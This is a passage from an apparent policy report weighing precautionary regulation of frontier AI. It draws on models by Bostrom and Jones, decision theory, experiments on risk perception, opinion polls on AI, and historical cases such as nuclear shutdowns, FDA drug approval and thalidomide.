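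About 170,000 people die every day, and their deaths are as final as any caused by AI. If faster progress would have saved some of them, delay also does irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026) builds on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing the development of advanced AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas Häggström compares it to jumping off a bridge.

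His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that a superintelligent AI would extend this to 1,400 by keeping death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. If the choice is between launching such an AI immediately and never launching it, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk up to 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If AI added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

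Bostrom then lets society wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in years is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *k*)], where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m* is today's death rate of 1 in 40 a year and *k* is the later rate of 1 in 1,400. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
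|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

If research makes almost no progress, people die waiting for an improvement that doesn't come. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when progress is in between.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. The example mandate would apply at about this stage. In Gan's model, though, a late pause cannot undo the danger people have already faced by then.

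In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, most people's actual preferences and any mention of consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

The objection about future people is the most damaging, because counting them would make extinction much worse but a short delay only slightly worse. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves them out and says his analysis does not imply any particular policy. The objection about consent is weaker, because patients who would die during a pause have not consented to it either.

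A temporary restriction may also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that officials could decide "not today" each time a launch date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off a plunge into cold water. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting, they may keep waiting. Suppose that testers in the earlier example would catch half of unsafe models, which makes waiting worth 60.5. If the restriction might never be lifted, in which case the model yields nothing, waiting beats immediate release only if the chance of that is below about 26%.

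Thierer's two-year expiry date would reduce this danger, but if a restriction lapsed automatically, developers could wait for it to end. A mandate with an achievable standard instead lets developers end the restriction by meeting that standard. Bostrom thinks such a rule might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that legislators may struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough.

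A pause can backfire in other ways. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Computing hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. An early pause that seems pointless may also make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they count against any delay.

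### Jones on growth and extinction

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) summarises the economist Charles Jones's 2024 model of how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth. In the model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Bostrom describes a version with a constant yearly risk, in which a planner chooses how long to run the AI. The answer depends greatly on how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI also reduces mortality, people should accept much larger risks.

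A rough calculation shows that longer lives can justify much more risk than greater wealth can. In the later paper, Jones values an average American's remaining 40 years of life at 180 years' consumption, or 4.5 years' consumption for each year of life. He also assumes that the benefit of consumption levels off, so unlimited wealth would raise the value of each year only to 5.5. Ignoring discounting, a person would accept at most an 18% risk of death for unlimited wealth, but up to 50% for another 40 years of life with no increase in wealth.

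Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the 2024 model by letting society pause deployment to work on safety and letting the economy grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because society can refuse to deploy AI immediately without giving up all growth or all the benefits of AI.

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

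In the central version of the model, the chance of extinction after ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The average of about 8% that Leigh cites comes from 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

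But in a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero. This happens when the initial risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the central case, the best amount under Jones's approximate rule would also be zero. Jones acknowledges that his inputs are guesses, so the large percentages should not be taken as budgets.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also conclude that society is investing far too little in AI safety, even under relatively conservative assumptions. Their framework compares fixed scenarios and cannot calculate the best rate of growth. A government could act on their result, or on Jones's, by paying for safety research without blocking any model.

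### Kaivanto's reconciliation

European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should fully assess and address the effects of their proposals on innovation. Some of its advocates want it to replace the precautionary principle. The economist Kim Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because both can follow from the same rule for making decisions with imperfect evidence.

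The rule comes from signal detection theory, which people use to choose how strong a warning must be before they act on it. A regulator should restrict a model if its test results are sufficiently more likely to come from an unsafe model than from a safe one. The required ratio is:

(chance of safe ÷ chance of unsafe) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed harm)

In the example of releasing now or waiting, the loss from a false alarm is 100, the loss from a missed harm is 1,000 and the chance of an unsafe model is 5%. The required ratio is therefore 19 × 0.1 = 1.9. The regulator should restrict the model if an unsafe model is more than 1.9 times as likely as a safe one to produce the results.

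If the loss from a missed harm were 1 million instead, the required ratio would fall to 0.0019. Almost any test result would then justify a restriction, and the regulator would have no reason to postpone it while scientists looked for proof, which is the position of weak precaution. If the loss were only 1, the ratio would be 1,900 and almost any result would justify release, as the weak innovation principle recommends. Between these extremes, the decision depends on the tests. If the tests are useless, every result is equally likely from safe and unsafe models, so the regulator should restrict the model only when the required ratio is below 1.

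Kaivanto includes in these costs the side effects of regulation and the option value that society loses by wrongly allowing an irreversible harm. He also requires the costs to be finite. Someone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, as Taleb and colleagues do, or who accepts no loss of innovation, cannot weigh extinction risk against lost innovation, so the strong versions of the two principles remain incompatible.

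This is a clear way to organise the disagreement, but it needs a prior probability that the model is unsafe, the input the two sides are least likely to agree on. Kaivanto suggests using regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and duration. Because a sandbox limits the possible damage, regulators and companies can learn from use before making a decision that is hard to reverse. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in 2024. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular uses of a general-purpose model but not for the model itself, since a trial in one hospital provides little evidence of what the model might do elsewhere.

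## Experiments and surveys on how people judge new risks

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, yet many people think it gives clear advice. He thinks this is because they apply it to only some of the risks, and that five habits of mind affect which ones they notice: dislike of losses, belief in a benevolent nature, reliance on examples that come easily to mind, neglect of probability and neglect of side effects. He also mentions self-interest, as when European farmers invoke precaution against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops. The evidence is much better for some of the five habits than for others.

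### Losses, nature and memory

Loss aversion means people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. In the classic experiments, people who had received a coffee mug, a chocolate bar or a pair of binoculars valued the item far more than people who had not. Sunstein infers that people see an injury from a new technology as a loss but a cure that never arrives as a missed gain, and therefore pay more attention to the injury.

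He connects this with status quo bias, a preference for an existing choice. Piara, Lam and Feldman tried to replicate four early tests of this bias in two experiments, each with just over 300 Americans, and found strong support in three. Those three were about budgets, investments and jobs, so they support the general bias but not the specific claim about new technologies.

Sunstein relies on a survey to show that people believe nature is benign. The public trusted natural chemicals much more than experts did, and 85% of toxicologists rejected the statement that natural chemicals are generally less harmful than man-made ones. The survey shows that the two groups disagree, but not that the public's belief makes it favour precaution. Trust in nature also has little to do with AI, since the alternative to a new model is usually older software. People also tolerate familiar risks, such as driving,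 more readily than new ones that are no more dangerous, and this related finding is more relevant to AI.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a list of well-known men and women and asked which sex had more names on it. People chose the sex whose names were more famous. The habit also affects real decisions, such as whether to buy earthquake insurance. Purchases rise sharply after an earthquake, then decline steadily as memories fade. Sunstein thinks the accident at Three Mile Island helped to persuade Americans that nuclear power called for precaution, while the French, who had no such accident to remember, never developed a strong movement against it. He doesn't call the habit irrational, because the past is often the best available guide to the future.

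### Emotion and probability

Probability neglect matters most for the AI dispute, because the case for a mandate depends so heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Different participants read different probabilities, and each named a price they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein reports these median answers:

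| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the price rose 18-fold for the penalty but by less than 50% for the shock. In his own experiment on arsenic in drinking water, Sunstein varied the risk of death from cancer from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The change had less effect on what people would pay when he described the cancer in emotionally gripping terms.

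The replication record is mixed. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred a less emotional prize when it was certain but a more emotional one when the chance of winning was low. According to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, *Many Labs 2* repeated this experiment and found a very small effect in the opposite direction. Across the 28 psychological findings that project repeated, the median effect was a quarter of its original size. But the project did not repeat the experiment with shocks, so it did not test the result in the table.

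Later experiments on unpleasant outcomes give the idea more support, though not all of them agree. Participants in *A shocking experiment* (2007) chose between lotteries that could give them real electric shocks, and responded to probability much as people in earlier studies did when they might lose money. *Money does not stink* directly compared real unpleasant smells with real losses of money, setting each sum at what the participant would pay to avoid the smell. People were less sensitive to probability when they gambled with smells than with money.

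Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students what they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects. The students then chose between drugs, for example one with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. A student who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia should prefer the second drug, since its expected loss is 2.50 francs rather than 3. The students also made the same choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the sum they had named for it. When the options differed in expected value, students chose the better one 61% of the time for money but only 49% of the time for side effects.

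In a later study, Pachur and colleagues tracked which information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. People also seemed more likely to compare only the worst outcomes, as maximin requires, even though they knew the odds. These experiments suggest that fear makes people less sensitive to probability, but the original shock result probably overstates how much.

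### Side effects

Sunstein considers neglect of side effects the largest of the five problems. His main evidence comes from the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region. They could drill wells, immunise children or improve the care of cattle, and the computer projected the results over several decades. Many participants, including highly educated ones, caused disasters. Some added cattle without foreseeing that the herds would overgraze the land. The few who succeeded either foresaw the full set of effects or took small, reversible steps.

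That warning to regulators applies equally to developers, since releasing a powerful technology also intervenes in a complex system. Both would do well to take small, reversible steps.

People also tend to treat risk and benefit as opposites. An earlier experiment found that people thought a technology less useful when it was described as riskier, and less risky when it was described as more useful. Efendic (2021) replicated this in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, which reports two studies covering three technologies. Reading about the dangers of a frontier model may therefore lead people to underestimate what would be lost under a mandate, and reading about new medicines may lead them to underestimate the danger.

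None of these experiments shows that fear of AI is mistaken, because people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. Sunstein, for example, thinks that probability neglect helps explain why people demand aggressive controls on greenhouse gases, but also that the facts seem to justify such controls.

### Too little precaution

The same habits can make people too relaxed. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood. Nobody remembers a catastrophe caused by AI, so the availability heuristic should make people underestimate the risk of one, unless films and news stories supply examples. Loss aversion can also favour developers, because once millions of people rely on a model, they will experience its withdrawal as a loss.

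Sunstein acknowledges that officials may ignore risks beyond the near future, that most people are unrealistically optimistic, and that some treat a risk as tiny to avoid worrying about it. He accepts that the precautionary principle might counteract these biases in practice, but objects that the people who would benefit from a new technology may be overlooked too.

People may also respond too weakly to the size of a disaster. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, argue that when people value something by feeling rather than by calculation, their valuation changes relatively little with scale. A voter who relies on feeling might therefore be almost as alarmed by ten thousand deaths as by ten million.

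Human extinction is the extreme case. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second means regarding extinction as uniquely bad. Some groups read a different version of the question, and the percentages who chose the second difference were:

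| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| With a very long and happy future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% |

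The usual answer to the original version, the first difference, makes sense if only deaths count, because going from no deaths to 80% kills four times as many people as going from 80% to 100%. But it leaves out everyone who might have lived later. A single reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who chose the second difference, which suggests that many participants had not thought about the future. Still, at least half of those who received the reminder did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

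In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely humans were to go extinct this century, from any cause. The median estimate was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese participants. Yet the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became governments' highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

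This is more consistent than it sounds. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, or about 4 million a year over a century. About 60 million people already die each year, so someone who gives no weight to future generations could reasonably put health care first.

But people's priorities do not seem to depend much on probability. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This reduced the median probability they then required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Neither this question nor 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value significantly changed how participants ranked extinction against health care, education and other concerns. If voters think about AI in the same way, better estimates of the risk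 may do little to change their support for a mandate.

The form of the question affects people's answers more. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When a different American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

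### Opinion polls on AI

Most polls about AI resemble the first of those two questions, because they do not ask people to give anything up. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say "too quickly" (76%) than Republicans (54%). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same overall share, 63%, for February, with 2% choosing "too slowly" and 16% not sure.

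People can think AI is moving too fast without fearing a catastrophe. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting American workers, and about half said it of promoting innovation.

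People can agree that AI is moving too fast and still disagree about how dangerous it is. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. YouGov recruits volunteers, which makes its samples less reliable than random ones.

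*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, leaving out polls of volunteers. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, although the size of the gap depended on the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. Americans are unusual in this respect. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones.

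In September 2026 Quinnipiac also asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes, probably rightly, that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But the words "could potentially" cover even small chances, so someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 might give the same answer as someone who puts it at 1 in 2. The majority's concern also doesn't show that the danger is real, since most respondents know little about how frontier models behave in tests.

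None of these questions describes a proof-of-safety mandate. The closest is from a Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The question presents a trade-off, but "careful" could mean anything from voluntary testing to a ban. The same voters disagreed about who should oversee the technology, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view compatible with many measures milder than a mandate.

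Public opinion is more relevant to Häggström's demand that a well-informed electorate consent to the risk. The polls suggest that many Americans are uneasy about the risks developers are taking, but they don't suggest that Americans are well informed. To find out whether voters would choose the example mandate, a pollster would have to tell them what risk it allows, how long it might delay new medicines and what could happen if other countries did not adopt it.

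## What past precaution cost and what its absence cost

Earlier restrictions on new technology give some idea of what a safety mandate might cost. Economists have studied several, usually by comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Defenders of precaution have mostly collected cases in which governments had a warning and did nothing.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

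In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The country's other reactors shut down over the next 14 months. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how many deaths the higher electricity prices caused. Prices rose further, by as much as 38%, in regions that had relied much more on nuclear power. As prices went up, households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. The evacuation around the plant had caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, so Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

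This comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake. Nothing the government did after the accident could prevent those deaths. The relevant number in 2011 was how many people further accidents might kill if the reactors kept running, which the study does not estimate. The version published in a journal in 2021 has a more neutral title, and its abstract no longer compares the two death tolls.

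Government campaigns to save energy, as well as prices, led people to use less electricity. The campaigns were large, and their targets varied between regions and over time. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) used that variation to show that the campaigns increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people turned off their air conditioning. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, puts the estimate at 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, most of them among the elderly. *Energy Saving May Kill* attributes most of the reduction in electricity use to non-financial incentives, which makes the effect of prices harder to isolate. The government could also have avoided some of the deaths without restarting a reactor, for instance by subsidising winter heating or telling old people to keep their air conditioning on.

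Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 in response to the Fukushima accident. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports made up most of the difference, and the net cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 version of the study estimated the cost at about $12 billion.

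The weak point is the assumption that Germany would otherwise have kept its reactors running. German governments had planned since 2000 to leave nuclear power, and a decision to extend the reactors' lives was only months old when the accident happened. Without the accident, a later government might have closed them anyway. In *Out of phase*, an article about the research, Deschenes (2022) says the results hold even after allowing for faster investment in renewable energy. He also concedes that the benefits of the exit, fewer accidents and less nuclear waste, are hard to quantify.

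The break-even rule gives a rough idea of how large those benefits would have to be. The Japanese government's 2016 estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident was ¥21.5 trillion, or about €175 billion. If closing the German reactors removed all risk of an accident in them and had no other benefits, the exit would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of an accident were at least:

| Cost of one accident | If the exit costs €3 billion a year | If the exit costs €8 billion a year |
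|---|---|---|
| €175 billion | 1 in 58 | 1 in 22 |
| €1 trillion | 1 in 333 | 1 in 125 |
| €8 trillion | 1 in 2,667 | 1 in 1,000 |

The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents as serious as Fukushima, counting Fukushima itself. At that rate, ten reactors would have such an accident about once in 1,000 years. Germany's nuclear exit therefore looks like a false alarm unless an accident there would have cost trillions of euros. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile.

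WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 24,000 early deaths, or about 1,600 a year, to the additional coal burning. The order of magnitude is believable, but WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, and its figure does not subtract deaths from any accidents the phase-out prevented.

Japan and Germany had allowed nuclear power for decades and restricted it after an accident. Critics present both shutdowns as examples of the precautionary principle, and Neidell and colleagues name the principle in their title, but permissionless innovation also relies on governments to respond to harm after it appears. If governments overreact to a frightening accident, as Germany probably did, responding afterwards may do more damage than defenders of permissionless innovation expect.

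### Sixty years of drug approval

American law has required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety since 1938. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that the drug works, and it made the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) necessary before an application could take effect. Until then, an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first major estimate of the cost in 1973. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021), he projected from market trends that companies would have introduced 41 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year, but they introduced 16. The number also fell by 54% relative to Britain, which makes it less likely that drug companies everywhere had run out of easy discoveries. Peltzman estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent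 to a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

Many of the old drugs did not work, so Congress may have wanted fewer new ones. Peltzman used evaluations by the American Medical Association to test whether the law had mainly kept out useless drugs. Useless drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before, and new drugs held on to their sales no better. This is reasonable but indirect evidence that the law did not improve the average drug, since a drug's popularity with doctors is an imperfect measure of whether it works. The thalidomide disaster, which had led Congress to act, may also have made companies more cautious even without the law.

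Peltzman's estimate is less relevant to an AI mandate than critics sometimes assume. American companies already had to show that their drugs were safe, so he measured the cost of adding a second requirement. His result supports the more general point that an expensive demand for evidence can more than halve the number of new products.

The estimate for Covid-19 vaccines is much larger. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Mulligan found that a half-year delay in approving them cost the United States about a trillion dollars. Part of the harm came from people turning to unproven remedies that the FDA didn't regulate. But this is the cost of delaying products that turned out to be safe and effective, which people know because companies tested them. Philipson and Sun (2008), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, report that only 8%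 of the drugs that companies apply to test on people win approval. An estimate of the average cost of delay would have to include the other 92%.

Generic drugs offer a cleaner test, because doctors have used the same ingredients for years and regulators have little left to learn about whether they work. In 2015 the FDA still took a median of 42 months to approve a generic. The delay mattered because a lone generic sold for only 6% less than the branded drug, while the discount with two generics on the market was 48%. After Scott Gottlieb took over the agency in 2017 and made competition a priority, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Prescription prices fell by 1.5% relative to other prices, after rising by 3.7% in the previous two years. Faster approval was probably one reason, but it cannot have been the only one, because prices fell by 5.1% in the two years after Gottlieb left, when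 approvals had slowed again.

A government can also reduce delay without lowering its standard of proof. Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid fees to the FDA in exchange for faster decisions. Philipson and Sun report gains of $18 billion to $31 billion, against a loss from less safe drugs of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so even the smallest gain exceeds the largest loss. The law sped up the FDA's review of the evidence but still required the clinical trials, which take up most of the 6.6 to 13 years of testing and approval. A legislature that adopted the example mandate could likewise pay for enough reviewers.

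The standard for approving drugs may be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. Drug trials usually allow an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated the threshold that would minimize expected harm from both approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. The threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%.

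Officials have their own reasons to prefer strictness. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves and too little to harm from drugs it holds back, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Patients injured by an approved drug can go to the newspapers, but those who die before a drug arrives rarely know that it would have saved them.

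### Golden rice and phone apps

Golden rice is a genetically modified crop that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that the delay in approving it had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. Using an option-value model, they calculated that the perceived costs of approval would have to be $199 million a year to justify waiting. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

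The estimate compares India as it was with an India where farmers could grow golden rice and people ate it, which assumes the rice was ready. The version announced in 2000 contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Stone and Glover (2016) point out in *Disembedding grain* that golden rice still yielded less than ordinary varieties in Philippine field trials years later, so farmers might not have wanted it. Plant breeding therefore explains some of the delay.

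Later events in the Philippines fit the critics' account better. The government approved the rice for commercial growing in 2021, but an appeals court relied on the precautionary principle to revoke the permit in 2024. By then several regulators, including the FDA, had found no safety problem with eating the rice.

In software, critics usually cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the market, and the number of new ones fell by half. The fall in new apps matters even though most apps attract few users, because developers cannot tell in advance which will succeed. When they launch half as many, some apps that would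 have become popular never appear. The researchers' model predicted that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

The study's basic comparison is between the years before and after the law. Nearly every app with European users had to comply, so it is hard to find an unaffected group. Google was also tightening its own rules for apps in the same period. The study puts no value on privacy, so the one-third fall in consumer benefit is a gross cost. If an app left because it could not operate without collecting data illegally, legislators may have wanted it to leave.

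The GDPR doesn't require anyone to get permission before releasing an app, but its example suggests that even an ordinary compliance burden can keep small developers out. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* gives the more recent case of a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the largest platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Larger companies can spread compliance costs over far more users.

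### Warnings that governments ignored

Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs. In September 1960 the FDA received an application to sell the drug in the United States. A reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, and the drug was still under review when doctors abroad identified the danger in November 1961. The United States had 17 known cases. About ten came from samples given to American doctors, and in the others the mothers had obtained the drug abroad. West Germany had roughly 5,000 cases, and at the same rate per head the United States would have had about 16,000.

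Critics of the FDA dispute what this shows. Hooper and Henderson, writing in 2024 in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, note that the agency had not rejected thalidomide and might eventually have approved it. They quote drug researchers who think even the stricter 1962 law would not have kept it out. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Hooper and Henderson's conclusion that this law became a second and worse disaster, because for six decades patients went without drugs that companies never developed.

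They are probably right that the tests of the time could have missed the danger. But the 1938 law had already protected Americans from thalidomide by making the company wait. During those 14 months, the evidence came from other countries, where the drug had harmed children. A country that delays an AI model could also learn from harm abroad if that harm stayed local, as with bad medical advice, but not if it were an engineered pandemic. The claim about a second disaster concerns the 1962 law, so it does not count against the 1938 law.

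The largest collection of ignored warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, with more than 30 case studies. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The European Union agreed on a full ban in 1999. By 1965 researchers had good reason to suspect, but had not proved, that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. A Dutch study cited in the first volume estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos then instead of in 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims than the 52,600 expected.

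Governments were warned about leaded petrol almost from the start. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died from making the lead additive. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, which the government then left largely to the industry. American drivers could still buy leaded petrol in the 1990s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By then researchers had linked childhood lead exposure to lower intelligence and adult exposure to heart disease.

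According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the agency's main conclusion from these cases was that by the time scientists had strong evidence of cause and effect, the harm had usually spread, and had sometimes resulted from lower exposures than anyone had worried about. The agency adds that modern technology makes this worse, because a company may have changed its product by the time the evidence is in and can then say that the new version is safe. AI developers replace their models far more often than chemical companies change their products.

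These histories show that waiting for proof can do great harm, but not how often early warnings are right, because in nearly all the older cases the harm turned out to be real. Thirty correct warnings would be impressive out of 50, but much less so out of 5,000. The Dutch calculation has a related problem, since it assumes that a government in 1965 would have picked asbestos from all the materials that scientists then suspected.

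### How many alarms were false

Hansen and Tickner (2013) tried to fill this gap in a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They looked for cases where a government had regulated as a precaution and the danger later turned out not to exist. They searched the literature for alleged false alarms and interviewed experts on regulation, which produced 88 cases. After examining each one, they accepted only four:

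- Saccharin. The United States required warning labels on this sweetener after rats developed bladder tumours, which researchers later traced to a process that doesn't occur in people.
- Swine flu. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine appears to have caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder.
- Food irradiation. Governments restricted the use of radiation to kill germs in food because they feared for consumers' health.
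- Southern corn leaf blight. American authorities prepared for the return of a maize disease that had ruined much of the 1970 harvest.

Two of the four alarms were about natural diseases, which leaves only saccharin and irradiation as false alarms about a product or technology.

Hansen and Tickner put the other 84 cases into several categories. In some the risk was real after all, and in others scientists still disagreed. Some alarms had never led to regulation. Other cases were trade-offs, in which regulation had reduced one danger but increased another.

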